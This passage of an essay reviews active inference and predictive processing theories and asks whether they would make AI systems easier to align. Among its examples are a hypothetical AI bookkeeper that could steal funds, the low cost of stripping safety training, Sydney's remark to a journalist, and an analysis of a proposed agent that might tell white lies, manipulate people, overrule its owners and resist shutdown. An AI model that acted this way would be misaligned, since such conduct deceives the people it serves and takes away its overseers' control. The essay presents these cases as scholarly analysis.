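All the agents with hard goals and a marked path succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft goals and a path took longer and still failed occasionally. Without a path, both kinds learned more slowly and did much worse for a while around episode 50, after which at least 60 per cent succeeded in most episodes. Among the agents without a path, those with soft goals did slightly better than those with hard ones. The agents without a path also learned more about the grid and found all six routes, so they might cope better if something blocked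 one of the routes.

The failures occur because the agent can give a lower risk score to a policy it has hardly tried than to one it knows will work. Suppose the preference is 0.92 for the target square and 0.01 for each of the other eight. A step that certainly ends on a wrong square has a risk of 4.6, but a step that seems equally likely to end on any of the nine squares has a risk of only 1.9. A familiar route that crosses three wrong squares before reaching the target has a total risk of about 13.9, while four steps with unknown outcomes have a total risk of 7.6.

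Two things limited the damage. Variational free energy counted against the unfamiliar policies, and the agents chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that recommended it, so one badly scored policy rarely determined the move. Trying an unfamiliar policy also teaches the agent where it leads, so this is partly exploration. Still, the bias toward unfamiliar routes came from how the formula compares distributions, not from anything specified in the preference. The grid is tiny, and the study leaves open how large the effect would be in a realistic environment.

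### Evidence from brains and behaviour

None of these simulations shows that people choose in this way. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* directly compares two models of people's choices that differ on the point separating policies A and C. In one, people match a preferred distribution, and in the other, they maximise expected utility. The matching model explained more of the variation in the choices of 21 of 24 people, though the overall difference was small, at 81 per cent against 78. The expected utility model was the matching model with one part removed, so the result supports that part and is less informative about the rest of active inference.

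*The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) describes this view of the brain as dominant, as Smith, Badcock and Friston did earlier, but reviews of the evidence are more reserved. *Prediction in action* lists predictions unique to active inference, including that goal-directed action relies on optimistically biased beliefs. It calls the support for active inference "fragmentary" because most studies were not designed to distinguish the theory from its competitors.

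Hodson, Mehta and Smith came to a similar view in a 2024 review. They found modest support for predictive coding, the best-known account of how the brain might carry out predictive processing in perception. Some of the positive results also fit models in which signals only travel inward and the brain detects features in them. Most studies of active inference had fitted its models to people's behaviour to describe differences between individuals or groups. The models fitted reasonably well, but researchers had done little to compare them formally with alternatives such as model-free reinforcement learning. A good fit alone is weak evidence, because a researcher who is free to choose the prior preference can make many kinds of behaviour look like active inference.

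## Would these theories make AI systems easier to align?

Building an AI system on active inference would not by itself give it good goals, because a designer can write a prior preference for lost parcels as easily as one for delivered parcels. William Ratoff, a philosopher at Trinity College Dublin, is more hopeful about predictive processing.

### Would a predictive AI pick up human morals?

Some philosophers want developers to build only AI that shares human values. Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, argues that bad actors are likely to ignore any such rule, but that the architecture of future AI could protect people even then. Ratoff claims that any AI with general intelligence will have a predictive processing architecture, perhaps because people choose it, because it is the easiest to build, or because no other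 kind can work. Ratoff also claims that an AI with this architecture will come to share people's moral motivations, such as valuing humanity as an end, whatever motivations it starts with.

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, set out the steps behind the second claim in a 2022 reply. A predictive processing agent learns and acts by minimising prediction error. If it learns from a record of human behaviour, it comes to expect what people usually do and acts to make that expectation come true. Most people have behaved fairly morally most of the time, and almost nobody has taken over the world. So the agent would not try to take over the world, even if it saw a way to.

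Suppose such an AI keeps a company's accounts and notices that it could move money out undetected. Most bookkeepers in its data did not steal, so it predicts that the money will stay where it is and leaves it there.

Millidge largely accepts this but thinks nobody would build a superintelligence that way, because people want one to do things they can't, and an agent that only reproduces ordinary human behaviour wouldn't do those things. This seems too strong, since models trained to predict human text are very useful, partly because they can imitate an expert when the context calls for one. But the same flexibility weakens the case for safety. If the context suggests that the bookkeeper is a swindler, a good predictor will predict theft. The record of human behaviour also includes few people with anything like the power of a superintelligence, and the emperors among them give little reason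 to expect good behaviour.

Millidge's main objection is that predictive processing is a method for reducing errors and doesn't specify what is compared to calculate them. An agent that compares its predicted sensory data with the data it receives will imitate what it has seen, but if it compares the present state of the world with a desired one, the same method will lead it to pursue that state, whatever it is. Engineers who build controllers on these principles write the desired state as a prior, and Millidge points out that such a prior can be translated into a utility function and back. Predictive processing is therefore an instance of the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can in principle go with any goal.

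Junker and colleagues distinguish two versions of predictive processing, and this distinction supports Millidge. In the standard models of the preference version, learning about the world does not change an agent's preferences. Such an agent could watch honest people and learn exactly how much they dislike lies without coming to dislike lying.

For Ratoff's conclusion to hold, an agent would have to learn its preferences from what it observes. Sajid and colleagues' agent did this, and it learned to seek obstacles because it met them often. An AI that learned this way among honest people might become honest, but one trained by a criminal gang probably would not, and concern about bad actors prompted the argument.

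Prediction might still help with alignment. In a later essay, *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge suggests that human values are mainly concepts people learn from language without any reward, and that reward signals help tie these concepts to behaviour. Millidge warns that many details are almost certainly wrong. If the outline is right, though, a model trained on human text could have a good concept of kindness, and alignment would largely consist of getting the model to act on it.

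### Language models and the missing loop

Ratoff's argument is about an architecture that AI might have one day. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) conclude that language models already fit active inference, except that they lack a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results.

On this view, training is the model's perception. The model predicts the next piece of text and changes its weights to reduce the error. Kulveit and colleagues compare its input to hearing nothing but other people's conversations, switching every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. Someone who overheard talk of a woman drawing her sword against heretics would have to consider whether it described a medieval war, a fantasy novel or a video game. A system that learns from such input has little to help it tell the real world from invented ones, which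 may be part of why language models make things up.

Kulveit and colleagues disagree with researchers who had described language models as passive. They argue that every word a model produces for a user is a small action. People publish the model's text, carry out its plans, pass its output to other software and pick up ideas from it. Some of the effects then appear in the text that later models train on. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once, but in 2023 a new generation of models arrived only about once a year, and little of what the previous generation had done showed up in its training data.

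Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to tighten the loop for commercial reasons, and listed three ways it could happen. A model's published output could end up in its successor's training data. Developers could fine-tune the next version on conversations with users. They could also update the model continuously as it talks to people, which would give the tightest loop.

They predicted two consequences, the first of which is greater self-awareness. Suppose a person's only view of the world came from dozens of security cameras in a large building. To find themselves on the screens, they could look for someone with their hair colour, but it would be quicker to wave and see who waves. Similarly, a model that sees the effects of its own output should find it easier to work out which part of the world it is. The second predicted consequence is a drive to change the world to match the model's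 predictions, even if nobody had tried to make the model more like an agent.

The prediction about a drive is less secure. Suppose a chatbot's users start to write like the chatbot, and its developers train the next version on their messages. The model can now predict those messages more easily. But ordinary training adjusts the weights to predict text that already exists, and doesn't reward the model for having made that text predictable. Users' writing could therefore become more like the model's without the model learning to cause that change. In active inference, the agent chooses actions based on what it expects them to bring about, and a faster feedback loop would not by itself make the model choose its outputs that way.

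Today's agents close the loop within a task. An agent fixing a program edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, all within seconds. Kulveit and colleagues already counted web search and learning within a conversation as a "minimal version" of the loop. In a 2024 podcast interview, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Daniel Filan suggested that even ordinary chat closes the loop, since the model reads each word it has just written. Kulveit more or less agreed, but compared this to a short-term memory that is never stored. The weights usually stay fixed during use, so once the task ends, the agent loses what it learned unless someone saves it.

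Kulveit also guessed that a model which had learned mostly without the loop would later find it hard to understand the effects of its own actions. METR reports that models can complete long tasks, which suggests that this handicap was small or that further training overcame it. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks where models act and see the results, so training closes part of the loop too. But this training rewards success at the task, so the resulting agents don't show whether predicting text in a closed loop would have produced a drive to change the world. It is also unknown what would happen if a model's weights were updated immediately on everything it did in use.

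### Where the preferences come from

In the interview with Filan, Kulveit said that an active inference system with no built-in preferences would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. Animals do more because evolution gave them built-in preferences, which the literature calls "fixed priors". One of these is the expectation of having a warm body, and other goals develop around it. Someone who learns that they wear a jacket when it is ten degrees outside comes to expect to be wearing one at that temperature, and puts it on to meet that expectation. Kulveit guesses that genes can carry enough information to specify goals like food, warmth and perhaps status, but not a choice of career.

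A language model that has only learned to predict text has no equivalent of a fixed prior. Later training is meant to add one by locking in the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan objected that these beliefs can't go very deep, because removing the safety training from a very large model costs less than a hundred dollars. Kulveit replied that people have fixed priors from the start and build their model of the world around those priors, whereas fine-tuning modifies a predictor that is already complete.

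If that is the reason, preferences that developers introduce early in training should be harder to remove. That would make it harder for someone to strip out a model's safeguards, but also harder for the developers to correct a preference they got wrong.

### An agent that models other people's well-being

Friston and several collaborators want an AI system to get its preferences from the people around it. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, sketch an agent that infers other agents' generative models and acts to fulfil the preferences it finds in them. They measure a person's well-being by

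well-being = log P(d)

where d is the data the person has at the time and P(d) is its probability under the person's own generative model. Harm is the same quantity with the sign reversed. On this definition, people do well when things go as their model says they should, and an assistant is aligned with someone if its behaviour is probable under that person's model of good help.

As an example, they translate Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Their agent cares only about harm to another person. Its prior preference assigns high probability to low harm, and the probability falls rapidly as harm increases. The agent chooses policies by their expected free energy. The ambiguity term makes it gather information first, for instance by asking what the person wants, and the risk term makes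 it avoid outcomes that are improbable under its prior preference.

A simplified case in which harm either happens or doesn't shows how cautious this is. Suppose the preference for "no harm" is 0.99. A policy with an even chance of harm has a risk of 1.61, and one that never causes harm has a risk of 0.01, so the agent strongly prefers the safe policy. But a policy that causes harm one time in a hundred has a risk of zero, so the agent slightly prefers it to the safe one, for the same reason that the parcel robot preferred to lose some parcels. This is an unfortunate property in a rule against harming people, though a designer can shrink the problem by moving the preference closer to certainty.

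The definition of well-being raises a larger problem. Da Costa and colleagues rely on the idea that in active inference "expectations are preferences". An essay on the same family of theories, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, describes someone whose generative model strongly predicts failure and suffering, and who may therefore act in ways that bring them about. Similarly, a man with chronic pain might give a 0.9 probability to being in pain tomorrow. Based on that expectation alone, the formula assigns 0.105 units of harm to a painful day and 2.303 to a pain-free one, so an assistant that followed it would not give him his painkillers.

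A defender could answer that the man also has a deeper expectation of a healthy body, which pain violates, so painkillers may still reduce his total prediction error. That is plausible, but the assistant would then have to distinguish what he forecasts from what he wants, and his behaviour may not show the difference.

Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge much of what the sketch leaves unsolved. When several people are involved, the agent needs a preference over the harm to all of them at once. They suggest treating each person equally and independently, but say that the choice is an ethical and societal question beyond their scope, and that it might be better to include all organisms. Kulveit's favourite example of conflicting wishes is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which in 2023 told a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft was presumably unhappy about it, but the journalist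 got a famous story. Kulveit points out that when wishes conflict and nobody has said how to combine them, almost any behaviour will be aligned with something.

The agent would also do what it thinks makes people better off, even when they order it to do otherwise. Da Costa and colleagues would therefore limit its power to intervene until it understands what is good for people better than they do themselves. They accept that a benevolent agent might tell white lies, and that a hostile one could use the same understanding of people to manipulate them.

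They expect the agent to learn to obey, because disobedience harms people, and to protect itself, because it can't help anyone if it no longer exists. The self-protection is worrying because an agent that overestimated its usefulness would have a reason to resist being switched off. An order from its owner might not overcome that resistance, since preventing harm ranks above obedience.

These ideas are a long way from a working system. One active inference program, AXIOM, has learned to play arcade games within 10,000 steps by modelling the objects on the screen, but no one has yet developed an agent that can represent other agents whose models differ from its own. Researchers reported gains for "Contemplative AI" in 2025, but they prompted ordinary language models to reflect on principles from contemplative traditions, so the results are evidence about prompting rather than active inference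 systems.

### Do organisms have goals that machines lack?

Kathryn Nave, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that these theories explain goals even in living things. She criticised the free energy principle in her thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), and then in a book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025). Friston's mathematical principle is that one can describe any system that persists as minimising variational free energy. According to Penguin Random House's page on the book, the principle's central claim is that a living system survives by consistently showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity.

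Nave thinks this view is backwards, because an organism constantly falls apart and rebuilds itself through metabolism, rather than being a stable thing that fends off disturbances. The structures that channel its energy depend on that energy for their own upkeep. For example, a cell's membrane holds its chemistry together, and the chemistry makes the membrane. A thermostat keeps temperature steady, but its casing would stay intact if the boiler broke. In Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), a podcast interview, she adds that organisms need variation as well as stability. For instance, some variability in how a person moves can protect their joints.

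She also complains that the mathematics has become flexible enough to describe almost anything after the fact, so we learn little from a successful description. She objects to treating active inference as the foundation of cognition, but not to using it to model regulation.

Defenders have a good reply to the charge about stability. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) objected that the principle assumes systems that eventually explore all their possible states, whereas an animal never comes close to doing so and its history matters. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, conceded that the version of the principle about states doesn't suit certain simple systems, but conjectured that a version about paths would do better. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) sets out such a version, which doesn't require a steady state.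 A caterpillar that turns into a butterfly never returns to its earlier states, but one can still ask which path of development is most probable.

These replies predate Nave's book, and they are weaker against her complaint about flexibility. The more systems the principle covers, the less it can explain what is special about organisms. Da Costa and colleagues start from the claim that the most likely behaviour maximises the evidence for a model of the world, which they themselves call a "tautology". They also note that a rock at rest can conform perfectly to someone's expectations without being helpful.

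If Nave is right, a language model that fits the mathematics of active inference doesn't necessarily have goals of its own. She told Brain Inspired that an AI system works within fixed limits and that only its developers can change its objective function. An agent with access to its own training code might be an exception. But a system can be dangerous without having goals in Nave's sense. New Books Network's page on *A Drive to Survive* mentions guided missiles among the systems that feedback theories describe. A missile has no metabolism and nothing at stake, but it still turns when its target turns. Levin's minimal notion of a goal may be enough to predict what an AI will do. Nave's notion seems more relevant to whether anything can matter to the AI, and so to whether people owe it anything.

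The two questions may be connected, however. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that training on human feedback can constrain a model's behaviour without giving it human-like motives. If so, people might not be able to reliably predict its behaviour in a new situation by considering what it wants, as they would with a person.

### Laukaityte's question

Ratoff asks whether prediction would give an AI moral motives, and Millidge asks what sets a predictive system's goal. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens to a predictor when it perceives the effects of its own actions. Da Costa and colleagues ask how an agent could learn what others prefer and act on it, and Nave asks what makes a goal an organism's own. Laukaityte's project asked what memory contributes to the forward-looking capacities of artificial systems. Answering that wouldn't settle the other questions, because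 memory could extend a system's plans by months whether its goals were kind or cruel, and whether or not they were its own.

Her question comes closest to Kulveit's, because today's agents leave the loop between action and perception open partly for lack of memory. If an agent records in a file that its last fix broke the program, and reads the file a week later, it perceives a result of its own action without any change to its weights. To test whether this produces the self-awareness that Kulveit and colleagues predict, one could give the same model its tasks with and without such a file, then ask it to distinguish its own earlier work from another model's.

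Kulveit is also looking for a "scale free" theory, in which a group and its members are agents of the same type. It would have to describe, for example, how a cult takes agency away from its members. Laukaityte's title applies "scale free" to memory, and she has published nothing that connects the term to conflicts between a group and its members.

Laukaityte and Nave share the idea that things can matter to a system. Dewey and Laukaityte define memory by a system's concerns, and Nave has an account of how organisms come to have something at stake. But Dewey and Laukaityte leave the explanation of "concern" to their talk, so their abstract doesn't show whether Laukaityte thinks a system needs a metabolism to have concerns.
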